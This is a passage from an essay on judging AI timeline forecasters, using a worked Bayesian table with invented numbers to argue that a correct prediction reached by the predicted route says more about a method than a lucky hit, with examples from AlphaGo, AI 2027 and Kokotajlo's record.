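An event is evidence about the world even if the person who predicted it was right by luck. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, everyone had good reason to expect more from learned networks, whatever they thought of Hsu's argument. Similarly, Christiano's plan to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 after an olympiad gold didn't depend on whether Yudkowsky had reasoned well.

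A bad argument for a date isn't evidence against the date. titotal showed that AI 2027's accelerating curve gave almost the same answer whatever data went into it. That is a reason to ignore the curve, but not to expect slow progress. Someone who had expected a superhuman coder around 2029 on other grounds could keep that forecast.

How much a hit shows about the method depends heavily on whether the outcome came about by the predicted route. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good method gets the date right half the time, and that its predicted route is correct in 80% of those cases. A poor method gets the date right 20% of the time, and its predicted route is correct in only 10% of those cases.

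| What happened | Chance with a good method | Chance with a poor method | Multiply the odds that the method is good by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit, by the predicted route | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Hit, by another route | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Miss | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

A judge who looks only at the result multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, for any hit. If she also checks the route, a hit is very strong evidence for the method when the route was right. When the route was wrong, the hit is weak evidence against the method, and on these numbers slightly worse for it than a miss. A method such as trend extrapolation names no route and so can't get it wrong, but a hit by that method multiplies the odds by only 2.5. This is one reason forecasters should commit to a mechanism when they have one.

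We should trust a person most on the kinds of questions she has been good at. Greco remarks that when Albert Belle, a poor fielder, makes a spectacular catch, people applaud but don't give him the credit they give Griffey, who makes such catches all the time. Similarly, Denrell and Fang found that the economists who made the boldest correct forecasts often had poor records overall. Kokotajlo has made more than one good forecast, but his record supports him more on some questions than on others. It is a good reason to listen to him on which technical step developers will take next, a weaker reason to rely on his exact years, and a still weaker reason to rely on his views on how AI will change politics.
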